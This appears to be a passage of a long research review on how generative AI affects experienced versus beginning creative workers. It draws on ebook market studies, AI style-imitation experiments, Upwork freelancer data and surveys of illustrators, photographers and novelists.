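To follow authors' careers, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every ebook in eight narrower categories, including fantasy, economics and American travel. Among authors who first published after 2022, more than 40% of books contained AI. Among those who had published earlier, the share was about 10%, and lower still for authors whose earlier books had done well. In 2023, books with AI had about 89% fewer ratings than books without it. Much of this gap reflects which authors use AI, because the difference was only about 35% between books by the same author. Both gaps had shrunk by 2025.

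In an earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who had started since chatbots arrived were less likely than earlier beginners to have a book among the month's 500 most-rated releases in those eight categories. One of these newcomers had published 456 titles, which had 37 ratings in total. They estimated that even the book ranked 100th in its category and month typically sells only 686 copies in five years, and the book ranked 1,000th sells 57.

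Established authors have increased their output since 2024, and in the newest version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel add that these authors' output of books produced without AI has held steady. This suggests that beginners have not pushed them out, but established authors could still be earning less from each book.

### More books than readers have time for

The usual reply to the self-publishing argument is that readers' time is limited, so each extra title makes it harder for any one book to find an audience. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), using 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily Amazon sales. Over the period, the number of these novels that sold each quarter grew 19.2-fold and their revenue grew 8.9-fold,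 so revenue per selling title fell by just over half.

That figure exaggerates the effect of AI. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so the number on sale started near zero and would have climbed steeply anyway. A fairer comparison uses each book's revenue in its first 90 days on sale. On this measure, revenue per selling book rose in 2024, but in six of eight genres it was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the other, a group combining fantasy, the supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common.

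This pattern fits the idea that AI books take readers from other books, but doesn't prove that they do, since genres differ in many other ways. It is also in some tension with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that human-written books received about as many ratings as before. But the two studies cover different kinds of books, and revenue in the first three months can fall even if the eventual number of readers doesn't.

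Books in which more than a quarter of the text appeared to be AI-written made up about 20% of observed sales by the spring of 2026, and the top one earned $643,000 before Amazon's share. But Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues could see only the name on the cover, so they couldn't tell whether a successful new name belonged to a beginner or to an experienced author using a pen name.

The study doesn't compare experienced authors with newcomers either, so it can't show which group the crowding hurts more. Readers with too many books to choose from may stick to names they know. The evidence suggests that self-publishing lets newcomers publish without an agent but doesn't give most of them an audience, and that authors who write without AI may also be earning less per book. If so, experience could lose some of its value without newcomers gaining much.

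### Is an established style easier to replace?

A client or reader who wants something in the style of a well-known artist can describe it to an AI model by naming the artist. Fame might therefore attract imitators as well as customers, since there is no such demand for a beginner's style.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how well AI imitates established authors. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Three AI models received the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

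At first, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers thought the AI passages were better written. The researchers then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After that, both groups preferred the AI passages.

| Readers | Chance of choosing fine-tuned AI for likeness to the author's style | Chance of choosing it for writing quality |
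|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 80% | 70% |

Computing for 100,000 words typically cost $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for one of the human writers. The $81 excludes the editing needed to turn raw passages into a novel, which could cost far more than the computing. Authors with more books were not easier to imitate, at least within the range tested. An author therefore doesn't seem to need a long career to be imitated, though a long career may create the demand for imitations.

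The human passages in this contest were also imitations. Readers never chose between the AI's imitation of Atwood and a new passage by Atwood herself, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can replace her. The AI beat talented writers near the start of their careers, whom publishers might otherwise have hired if they wanted more books in an established author's manner.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues looked for signs of borrowing in books that had sold. They searched for phrases of at least five words that occur in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the internet. These phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 38% in the 50 top-earning books without any. Among the best-selling AI books, those with more such phrases tended to earn more. But the method can't identify whose phrases they were,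 so it doesn't show that established authors were the main source.

### Copyright and a real name

American copyright law protects an author's words but not her style, so a convincing imitation may be legal. Authors have instead challenged the copying of their books to train AI models. One question is whether this copying is fair use, which depends partly on how much it harms the market for the original books.

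In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued Meta over the training of its Llama model. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he accepted that a flood of competing AI books could count as such harm. He supposed that an author with devoted readers, such as Agatha Christie, would lose little to AI, while "the next Agatha Christie" might never get noticed. His reasoning supports the view that established authors are safer than newcomers.

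Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon disagree, because readers in their study preferred imitations of the kind of distinctive author he thought safe. They argue that training a model on one author's works to imitate her should not be fair use. Even if courts agreed, an author might struggle to discover that someone had done it, because Pangram's detector flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The studies of the book market used later tests by the same company, so they too may have counted some AI books as human.

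The blind test can't settle the disagreement with the judge, because it hid the authors' names. Someone buying a novel usually sees who wrote it, and an imitator can't legitimately sell a book as Atwood's. Readers may also care how a book was written. In interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who learned that they had preferred AI passages began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. No one has tested whether book buyers feel the same and would pay more because of it.

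A name probably protects novelists better than illustrators. Someone who buys a box of tea rarely knows who drew the picture on it. An imitation may serve the client just as well, unless the client wants to advertise the artist, as Burberry did. Some of Jacky Winter's clients have already tried using imitations.

### What would tell the two views apart?

The most useful comparison would be between experienced workers with and without connections. If connections protect people, an illustrator with an agent and regular clients should lose less work than an equally skilled and experienced illustrator with neither. If AI mainly reduces the value of experience, both illustrators' fees should fall towards a beginner's. Some studies of freelance platforms have found that top freelancers lost at least as much as others. This fits the second view, but a freelancer with excellent ratings may have no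 private connections to protect her.

Researchers could compare what experienced workers and beginners charge for similar jobs to see whether clients now pay a smaller premium for experience. They would have to include beginners who no longer get hired at all. If only the best beginners still find work, the average fee among hired beginners rises and the gap appears to shrink, even though most beginners are worse off.

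If AI helps newcomers compete, they should win a growing share of commissions and readers as experienced workers lose work. A narrower gap in fees would not be enough to show this, because the gap may also narrow if clients replace both groups with software, which wouldn't benefit newcomers.

Finally, who loses more can depend on whether losses are measured in money or as a percentage of income. If an experienced illustrator's income falls from £40,000 to £30,000 and a beginner's falls from £4,000 to £2,000, the experienced illustrator loses five times as much money, but only a quarter of their income, while the beginner loses half.

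## What happened to experienced freelancers on online platforms

Freelance platforms are convenient for studying whether a strong record protects people from AI, because researchers can download, for example, the past jobs, client ratings and hourly rates of tens of thousands of people on Upwork. The best-known studies end in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so they measure how clients reacted to much weaker software than is available now.

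### Comparing two changes

Freelancers' earnings go up and down for many reasons besides AI. To isolate AI's effect, these studies use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in a group that AI affects with the change in a group it affects less. The following example uses invented figures for average monthly earnings.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
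| Copywriters | £500 | £460 | −£40 |
| Video editors | £400 | £420 | +£20 |

The copywriters lost £40. Over the same months the video editors gained £20, perhaps because clients were spending more on all kinds of work. If the copywriters would also have gained £20 without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT cost them £60.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the two groups would have kept following similar trends without ChatGPT. Researchers can check only that the trends were similar before the release. The estimate will also be wrong if AI affects the comparison group. For example, if copywriters who run out of work start bidding for video editing jobs, they lower video editors' earnings, and the method underestimates how much ChatGPT reduced copywriters' earnings.

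To test whether a strong record helps, researchers repeat the calculation separately for freelancers with better and worse records. If ChatGPT reduced top-rated copywriters' earnings by as large a percentage as other copywriters' earnings, their ratings did not protect them.

### Top-rated writers and designers on Upwork

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) reconstructed the monthly earnings of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from profiles and work histories downloaded in April 2023. They compared people who sold writing, proofreading and copyediting with people in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release. In a separate analysis, they looked at designers, image editors and artists before and after April 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. Its rival Midjourney followed in July.

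| Change relative to less affected occupations | Writers, after ChatGPT | Designers and artists, after image tools |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs per month | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Monthly earnings | −5.2% | −5.2% |
| Chance of starting any job in a month | −1.2 percentage points | −1.4 percentage points |

The falls were nearly identical for different tools released at different times, which makes it less likely that something other than AI caused them. The average freelancer in the sample started a job every two or three months and earned around $200 a month on the platform, so a 5% fall is only about $10 a month.

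The percentages are rough because most freelancers start no job in a typical month, and the results depend on how the statistical model handles those zeros. When Hui and colleagues used standard models for counts instead of their main method, writers' jobs fell by about 14% and designers' by 3% to 5%, although one of the two estimates for designers could easily have been chance. The evidence for a fall in earnings is weaker than for a fall in jobs. Without adjustments for each freelancer's past work and feedback, the estimated fall in earnings shrank to 3.5% for writers and 2.2% for designers, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

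Hui and colleagues then tested whether freelancers with better records were hurt less. They had no direct measure of quality, so they used six proxies. Three came from the freelancers' work history before the AI tools appeared: the number of past jobs, total past earnings, and the level of expertise past clients had requested. The other three came from their profile pages: Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, the hourly rate, and the success rate on earlier jobs.

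| Did freelancers who scored higher lose more? | Writers' jobs | Writers' earnings | Designers' jobs | Designers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past jobs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Past earnings | Yes | Weak sign | Yes | Yes |
| Expertise clients asked for | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Top Rated badge | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hourly rate | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
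| Success rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Freelancers with a better record did not clearly lose less in any of the 24 comparisons, which is fairly firm evidence that a good public record gave no protection on Upwork in those months. The evidence that top freelancers lost more is patchier, and the paper calls it only suggestive. Among writers, earnings fell by around 13% for those with the badge and 5% for those without it, but the badge made no clear difference among designers. The number of past jobs, the closest measure of plain experience, made no clear difference for any group.

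Later accounts make stronger claims. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same three researchers, says high-skill freelancers are "disproportionately affected" and includes contract history among the measures that show this. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, quotes Hui as saying that every 1% increase in past earnings brought an additional 1.7% fall in monthly income. The paper's text has the same wording, but its tables use a logarithmic scale, on which the extra 1.7% corresponds to past earnings about 2.7 times as high. A writer who had earned twice as much as another therefore lost about an extra 1.2% of her income, whereas the press release's wording implies an extra 70%.

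Top freelancers might also appear to lose more because people with no work have no earnings to lose. Writers with a success rate of zero saw almost no change in earnings, while those with a perfect rate lost roughly a tenth of theirs. The spread of the scores suggests that more than a third of the sample had a rate at or near zero, probably because they had finished hardly any jobs. This can't be the whole explanation, since people with few past jobs should then have lost less as well, and they didn't clearly do so.

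Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may have gained more than stronger ones from using AI themselves. They also found that high-quality freelancers charged more per job and did not cut their prices much after AI tools appeared, which would have made them the easiest to undercut. In the invented example of a client choosing a picture, the known illustrator and the newcomer charged the same. If the known illustrator had charged much more, her advantage could have disappeared before AI improved at all.

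### Fewer posts to bid on

A freelancer's earnings can fall because clients want less work or because she stops looking for it. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) measured client demand separately by counting job posts. They collected 1,386,642 posts from a large, unnamed platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They grouped the posts by the skills clients listed and used data entry, audio and video work as the comparison group.

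Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing, software and engineering had fallen by 21% relative to the comparison group. Posts for writing fell by 30%, software and web development by 21%, and engineering by 10%. After the image generators appeared, posts for graphic design fell by 18% and those for 3D modelling by 16%. Posts also fell more in the kinds of work where more people searched Google for ways to use ChatGPT.

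The design result may exaggerate what happened to designers as a whole. Demirci and colleagues averaged over countries and weeks, so a country with a handful of posts appears to count as much as one with thousands. In the raw totals, graphic design grew from about 22% to 24% of posts, almost exactly in line with the comparison group. Writing shrank on both measures, from 10% of posts to 8%.

In the published version of the paper, Demirci and colleagues add that the remaining posts in writing and coding were for more complex jobs and offered higher pay, while more freelancers competed for each one. Such jobs ought to suit experienced people, but we can't tell from a post who got the job, or whether anyone did. In these data, clients awarded as few as 25% of the jobs they posted. If many of the clients who switched to ChatGPT were those who had posted jobs without hiring anyone, posts would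 fall much faster than freelancers' actual work. That may partly explain why the 21% drop here is so much larger than the 2% drop on Upwork.

### What kind of freelancer did clients ask for?

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) divides demand for freelancers by the level of experience that clients on the platform request in their job posts. Clients can ask for an inexperienced freelancer at a low rate, an intermediate one, or an experienced one at a higher rate. About 10% of posts are for inexperienced freelancers, 60% for intermediate ones and 30% for experienced ones.

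Teutloff and colleagues sorted more than 3 million posts, from January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 groups by skill. They called 12 groups *substitutable*, meaning that a non-expert with a chatbot could do the work about as well as an expert. In 59 *complementary* groups, a chatbot could halve an expert's time but not replace the expert. They classed the other 45 as unaffected, including illustration and graphic design, because the first version of ChatGPT could not make pictures, though other software already could. Removing graphic design from the comparison group hardly changed the results.

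After ChatGPT's release, job posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to unaffected work. Jobs of up to three weeks accounted for most of the loss. Posts for "about us" pages fell by 59%, blog writing by 20%, and translation between Western European languages by 23%. Posts for fiction writing and editing did not fall significantly.

In substitutable work, demand fell by similar amounts at every experience level clients asked for. In complementary work, Teutloff and colleagues report that demand for novices fell, while demand for the other levels did not change significantly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) treats this as evidence against the idea that less skilled workers gain most from AI.

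However, this decline is relative to unaffected work, where posts for novices were growing rapidly. We can use the coefficients Teutloff and colleagues published to roughly estimate the absolute change in the number of posts.

| Level the client asked for | Unaffected work | Complementary work | Substitutable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +34% | +14% | +11% |
| Intermediate | +14% | +11% | −14% |
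| Veteran | +19% | +14% | −12% |

In complementary work, posts for novices grew as fast as posts for veterans. This counts as a decline only if novice posts would otherwise have matched the 34% growth in unaffected work. That is possible, but novice posts are the smallest category and the most likely to fluctuate. In writing and translation, posts for novices increased while posts for more experienced freelancers fell, which might mean that clients had begun to think a cheap freelancer was good enough. The differences between experience levels in those fields could also be due to chance.

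Clients can also hire someone at a different level from the one they advertised for. A veteran short of work may take a novice's job at a novice's rate, and the post will still count as demand for novices. This kind of competition was probably growing, since applicants per post in substitutable work rose by about a fifth.

### Leaving, or changing trade

Studies of people and studies of posts can disagree because some freelancers leave the platform. Suppose ten beginners each earn £100 a month. Five give up and delete their accounts, and the other five start earning £110. Average earnings among those still on the site have risen by 10%, but the original ten together earn 45% less. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were active in April 2023, so they would have missed the five who left. If struggling beginners were more likely to leave than struggling veterans, their figures make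 beginners look safer than they were. Platforms hold the records that would correct this bias. Freelancer.com, for instance, gave Galdin and Silbert access to each applicant's complete work history for their research on job applications.

Other freelancers change what they sell. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked jobs and bids on a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023. In work exposed to ChatGPT, the number of jobs fell faster than the number of bids, so there was more competition for each job. The number of bidders fell less in programming than in other exposed fields, because ChatGPT helped freelancers from those fields write code. Programming jobs paid $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs.

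Most of the freelancers who moved to new kinds of work had good reviews and high earnings per bid, and those who moved earned more as a result. A good record may therefore have gone with an ability to find new work, even where it didn't protect existing work. Hui and colleagues would tend to miss this because they kept only freelancers who offered services in a single field, about 85% of the total. Their sample could have excluded a successful copywriter who had added web development to her profile, while keeping successful copywriters who had not adapted.

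Designers may have split in a similar way. Teutloff and colleagues cite research by Lysyakov and Viswanathan, who found that when image-generating AI threatened a design platform, weaker designers left and more capable ones moved to complex tasks. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, likewise expects freelancers with complex expertise to adapt better than those whose skills are easily replaced by someone else's. None of this shows that experience itself protects freelancers. A copywriter who moves into programming benefits from her ability to learn, but her years of writing advertisements may count for little there.

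### Do clients still pay for a reputation?

In a more recent working paper, summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied how clients choose freelancers on Upwork. They found that in fields where AI can do much of the work, clients now put less value on the credentials, polished pitches and reputations of experienced freelancers, who also charge more. This finding is closer to the rival view's central claim than a fall in earnings is, because it concerns what clients are willing to reward.

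This seems to conflict with Cui and colleagues' finding that reputation scores mattered more on Freelancer.com once software could write cover letters. But AI can affect hiring in two ways at once. Ratings become more useful when AI writes the applications, but clients may care less which applicant they choose when it can also do much of the job. Both could be true for copywriting, in which case ratings would matter more in choosing among applicants, but the best-rated freelancers couldn't charge as much extra.

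AI also seems to have weakened the advantage of being a native English speaker, which is separate from experience. In a working paper described in NUS IREUS's *Levelling the playing field*, Cao and Li (2025) found that ChatGPT eroded this advantage on Upwork. Experienced freelancers who owed some of their success to fluent English may therefore face more competitors than before, including other experienced freelancers.

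As AI has spread, it has become harder to tell which changes in freelance work it caused, because few kinds of work remain unaffected enough to serve as a comparison. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) ranks 63 kinds of work on Upwork by how much people use ChatGPT for them, and compares each one's share of job posts in the first half of 2023 with its share in the second half of 2025. The paper does not attribute the changes to ChatGPT. The comparison also starts after ChatGPT's release, when posts for writing had already dropped.

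### Retraining and repairing

Experienced freelancers whose speciality is losing value have to learn new skills in their own time. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 freelancers recruited through Upwork and interviewed 20 of them. All had at least a year's experience on a platform and had used AI to learn new skills. Nearly 60% trained daily or weekly. Imteyaz and colleagues describe a shift from learning for growth to learning for survival, in which people study whatever will win the next job. One interviewee was still trying to master Google's advertising tools when clients began to want TikTok's, then X's and LinkedIn's.

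In the survey, 33 people mentioned stiffer competition, often from newcomers. "Beginners can now use AI to perform tasks that once required deep expertise," one wrote. The researchers did not check whether beginners were winning these jobs.

New skills are also hard to prove. Imteyaz and colleagues call them "invisible competencies", because a freelancer who has taught herself data analysis with a chatbot has no client who can vouch for it. Clients can tell little about her data analysis from five-star reviews for copywriting. Those reviews can even discourage her from trying unfamiliar work, since a bad review would damage the rating that brings in her usual jobs. Yet Liu and colleagues found that well-reviewed freelancers were the most likely to switch to programming, so the risk evidently did not deter them all.

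Veterans may also stay in their field but end up with worse work. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that clients now generate a first draft themselves and hire freelancers to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. Translators went through this earlier, when agencies and clients began paying them a reduced rate to correct machine translations. Correcting can take more care than translating from scratch, because a fluent sentence may hide a mistake.

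Experienced writers are more likely to notice AI's mistakes, but according to Rajpal, clients treat correcting them as work that almost anyone can do and pay accordingly. Writers who spend their days removing these errors also get less practice at writing. Rajpal expects that better AI will eventually do the correcting too, leaving these freelancers without their old skill or a new one. This is a forecast from a position paper that draws on ongoing interviews and has no figures for how many freelancers have lost skills or pay.

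Freelancers may use AI even when they see it replacing work like theirs. Of 30 Bangladeshi platform workers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 used AI in their work, and 13 of those 21 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them. One of the 13, Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old graphic designer and video editor, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now took AI 15 minutes at most, and that many designers were losing their jobs.

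### A rating is not a relationship

A Top Rated badge gives a freelancer a public reputation but no private connections. It is probably weak evidence of ability, like the ratings that Galdin and Silbert studied on Freelancer.com. If connections protect people by making it easy to check who is good, a badge should offer only a little protection. The badge's failure to protect freelancers on Upwork is therefore only slight evidence against the idea that connections protect people.

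This evidence gives more reason to doubt that other forms of public reputation, such as prizes, published credits and a respected agency's name, protect the established workers who rely on them. If clients in exposed fields have stopped paying extra for public reputation, an illustrator can't assume that hers will protect her. The platform studies don't show whether an agent who phones art directors on her behalf, or a publisher who has already signed her next book, would make her safer.

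The work differs too, because clients on these platforms mostly buy short, self-contained jobs. Demirci and colleagues note that such clients do not usually form long-term relationships with freelancers. Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to longer-term employment, where one person does many connected tasks and firms have stronger reasons to hire skilled people. Commissioning a picture book falls between these two kinds of work. The job lasts for months and a poor result is expensive, but the illustrator is still a freelancer, and the publisher does not have to hire them again.

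Some losses would reach even a well-connected illustrator. Demirci, Teutloff and their colleagues found that clients posted fewer jobs. If a client has decided to generate a picture with AI, there is no commission for an agent to recommend her for. The agent can help only by persuading the client to hire an illustrator instead, or by knowing other clients who still commission people.

Researchers could learn more about relationships from platform data than these studies have. Some Upwork freelancers work repeatedly for the same client, while others find a new client for every job. Comparing freelancers from the two groups who have similar ratings and earnings would come close to testing whether connections protect experienced workers, though it would miss clients who had taken a trusted freelancer off the platform. Hui and colleagues collected identifiers for the clients behind public job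 posts, which make up about half the total, but did not report whether freelancers with regular clients lost less work.

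## What surveys of illustrators, authors and photographers show

Trade associations can survey people whom platform studies miss, such as illustrators with agents and novelists with publishers. If connections protect experienced workers, these people should have lost less work to AI than others in the same trades. The published results seldom compare the two groups, so we need indirect evidence, such as how much people lost and what kinds of client they work for.

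### How many have lost work?

The Society of Authors asked its 12,500 members and other authors about AI in January 2024, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024). It received 787 replies. A third of translators and a quarter of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*.

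A year later the Association of Illustrators (AOI), also British, surveyed its members in response to a government consultation on copyright. More than 32% had lost work, and they reported average losses of £9,262 each, according to SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026). When the AOI surveyed illustrators again in 2026, 46% of the 549 who replied had lost work because a client chose to use AI. The table gives other results from 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of the findings.

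| What illustrators reported in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Clients sent AI images in a brief or mood board | 62% |
| A client used AI and they lost the work | 46% |
| Clients asked them to copy, alter or redraw an AI image | 36% |
| Clients pressed them to accept lower fees | 31% |
| Clients asked them to work faster | 27% |

The share could have risen from 32% to 46% even if respondents were losing work to AI at a steady pace, because the question seems to have covered any work they had ever lost. If the same people had answered both times, the rise would mean that about one in five of those who had lost nothing by 2025 first lost work to AI during the following year. But different people answered, and the AOI recruited them differently.

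Illustrators in Germany reported an even steeper change. *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025*, a survey of 856 illustrators by the professional association Illustratoren Organisation (2025), found that 63% felt the effects of AI image generators, up from 23% in its 2023 survey. The association ran the survey between June and September 2025, inviting its members by letter and others through social media. Feeling the effects doesn't necessarily mean losing a job, since it could include receiving an AI image in a brief.

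Photographers reported the most losses. The Association of Photographers (AOP), a British body with about 3,000 members, found in January 2026 that 58% of respondents had lost commissioned work to AI. Yet PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that respondents' incomes had risen by 10% in a year, even as commissions fell. If so, either the remaining commissions paid better or photographers were earning more from other sources. Photographers who had lost most of their work may also have left the association, which would raise the average income of those who stayed.

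Accounts of the earlier AOP surveys conflict. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) gives 58% for 2025 as well, and says the average reported loss more than doubled in the following year. But 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gives 30% for September 2024 and an increase of "21 per cent" by February 2025. The February figure would be 51% if the increase is in percentage points, or about 36% if it is relative to the earlier figure. We can be fairly sure that many photographers have lost commissions, but not that the share has stopped rising.

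### Keeping the client on worse terms

More than a third of the illustrators in the AOI's 2026 survey had been asked to copy, alter or redraw AI images. An illustrator who accepts such a job keeps the client but may earn less and enjoy the work less. In the earlier invented example, a client kept hiring an illustrator she knew, but only while the fee was low enough to compete with AI. The 31% of illustrators whose clients pressed them to charge less may be in a similar position.

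Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comics artists have both lost jobs to AI and found work redrawing or refining its output. A comics artist who replaces a commission with a correction job at half the fee might report lost work in one survey and full employment in another.

In Jiang and colleagues' survey of 378 professional visual artists, 33% said clients or employers now expected them to finish tasks sooner, while 65% had seen no change. AI had weakened their individual bargaining power, according to 57% of the artists, while 6% felt it had strengthened it. If connections protect people, artists with agents should report less of this pressure, because much of an agent's job is negotiating. Jiang and colleagues did not publish a comparison of artists with and without agents.

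More than half of the AOI's respondents said their illustration income had fallen in the past year, and 22% of those said it had fallen by more than half. The association warned against blaming AI for all of this, because the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years. Illustrators can usually tell when they are getting less work, but only some clients explain why. In the German survey, 58% of illustrators wanted to do more illustration, and the obstacle they mentioned most often was a shortage of commissions.

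### Large losses usually need large incomes

The AOI also asked illustrators how much money they had lost. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past year. Four in ten had lost at least £5,000, and almost a quarter had lost £10,000 or more. The median loss in this group was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000. The 2025 average of £9,262 was probably higher because a few people had very large losses, so the two surveys don't show that losses shrank.

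These sums are large for British illustrators, whose median earnings were £12,500 in the 2024 survey of visual artists. A newcomer who makes £4,000 a year could report losing £10,000 only by counting jobs she had hoped to get. Most of the illustrators who lost £10,000 or more must have had a good deal of paid work beforehand, so they were probably experienced.

The photographers' figures suggest the same. In early 2025 the AOP put the average loss at £14,400 per photographer, according to 1854 Photography, which is more than the median photographer earned in the 2024 survey. The AOP's members include David Bailey and Rankin, and some members have far more than £14,400 to lose. The AOP also estimated a total loss of £43.2 million across its membership, which is exactly £14,400 for each of 3,000 members. The estimate therefore assumes that members who didn't answer the survey lost as much on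 average as those who did.

Experienced workers can evidently lose a lot of money to AI. Connections may still offer some protection, because experienced workers may have lost a smaller share of their income than beginners did. The published figures don't show whether this happened, since they give losses in pounds, not as a share of each person's earlier income.

### Who answers a survey about AI?

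People who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. The Association of Illustrators said in *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the invitation to the 2026 survey, that it would use the answers for campaigning and in conversations with the government. It asked people to reply whether or not AI had affected them, and to share the link with illustrators, agents, educators and graduates. Angry illustrators may have shared it more than contented ones.

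About 600 of the AOP's 3,000 members replied to its survey. The share of all members who had lost work would be 12% if none of the other 2,400 had, and 92% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the replies alone how close the true figure is to 58%. The AOP released its results in the same week that it and four other organisations launched a joint report, described in Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, in which they called on the British government to protect creators' rights.

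Jiang and colleagues chose their participants more carefully. They recruited 35 artists through trusted contacts and flyers at a convention for professionals. The other 343 came through social media between October 2025 and January 2026, and had to supply evidence that they were professionals, such as a portfolio. This kept out impostors, but the researchers acknowledge that people with strong negative views of generative AI may have been more likely to respond. Of those who answered, 99% disliked it. More than half of the artists lived in the United States and only 14 in the United Kingdom.

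Their respondents were also more pessimistic about AI's general effects than about their own incomes. While 90% said AI had reduced opportunities to earn, 54% said it had reduced their own income, and most of the rest reported no effect either way. Artists can sincerely believe that AI is damaging their profession before it has reduced their own income.

A biased sample can still be useful for comparing groups. If people with losses are more likely to respond, whether or not they have agents, the survey will exaggerate losses in both groups, but the difference between them may still be roughly right. The AOI compared marginalised illustrators with others and found a large difference, but the figures in 新京报 aren't broken down by experience or representation.

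### Published novelists and their other jobs

Clementine Collett's survey for the University of Cambridge reached many people who already had strong connections. It ran from February to May 2025 and collected anonymous answers from 258 novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 publishing professionals. About 90% of the novelists had traditional publishers, and the rest self-published. Of the novelists, 39% said AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future.

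The university doesn't give separate figures for novelists with publishers, but we can work out a minimum. The 39% amounts to about 101 novelists, and only about 26 in the sample were self-published. Even if all 26 had lost income, about 75 of the other 232 had too, so at least 32% of the novelists with publishers had lost income to AI.

A publisher can protect only the part of an author's income that comes from the publisher. Collett says that the copywriting and translation on which most authors rely for extra income are "rapidly drying up" because of AI. If a novelist earns £7,000 a year from her books and £14,000 from copywriting, and loses half of her copywriting to AI, her income falls from £21,000 to £14,000, even though her publisher pays her as much as before. Her literary agent can't do much about it, because he sells her books and doesn't deal with the companies that bought her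 copywriting.

Losing side work could eventually end the novelist's connection with her publisher too. If she has to take a full-time job, she may not finish her next book on time, and her editor can't keep publishing her if she stops writing. Comics creators also depend on other income. Of those who earn from traditional publishing, 89% make less than the National Living Wage, the legal minimum for most adult workers in Britain, according to the *UK Comic Creators Research Report 2026* (summarised in downthetubes, 2026).

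AI can also reduce what novelists earn from their books. Some told Collett that they were competing with large numbers of AI-generated books, and others had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written. Some suspected that AI had written bad reviews that mixed up their characters. The university doesn't say how much of the lost income came from books and how much from side work, so we can't tell how well publishers protected income from books.

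The novelists, agents and publishing staff thought AI threatened writers in some genres more than others. Two-thirds considered romance writers "extremely threatened", and around 60% said the same of thriller and crime writers. These are predictions, as are many of the worries about job security in Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*. If the predictions are right, a romance writer with an excellent agent could lose more than a literary novelist without one.

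### Publishing clients and advertising clients

The kind of client may matter more than the illustrator's connections. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that publishing clients "definitely discourage AI" and that advertising clients do so less. This is one person's account, and the researchers did not publish a count by type of client. About a third of their respondents said that clients or superiors discouraged AI, about a third said they encouraged it, and about a third said they did neither. Most of those whose clients discouraged it were freelancers or worked directly with clients, while encouragement came more often from employers.

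About 403 illustrators, including 146 in the United Kingdom, responded to a survey on pricing, according to Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026). In what appears to be a summary of the same survey, Scott, in *The 21% Who Feel Paid, and What They Have in Common*, reports that around 60% of illustrators said AI had affected their work or income in the past year. He also gives figures by field, from 24% in publishing to 40% in motion (moving images), with advertising, packaging and editorial work in the low to middle thirties. Scott doesn't define these figures, but they are all well below 60%, so they probably give the share who reported a significant effect.

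So publishing seems to have been somewhat safer than advertising, though not safe. Book work can also pay poorly. In the German survey, children's books were the most common field but had the lowest hourly rate, €46, compared with €173 for drawing live notes at meetings and events.

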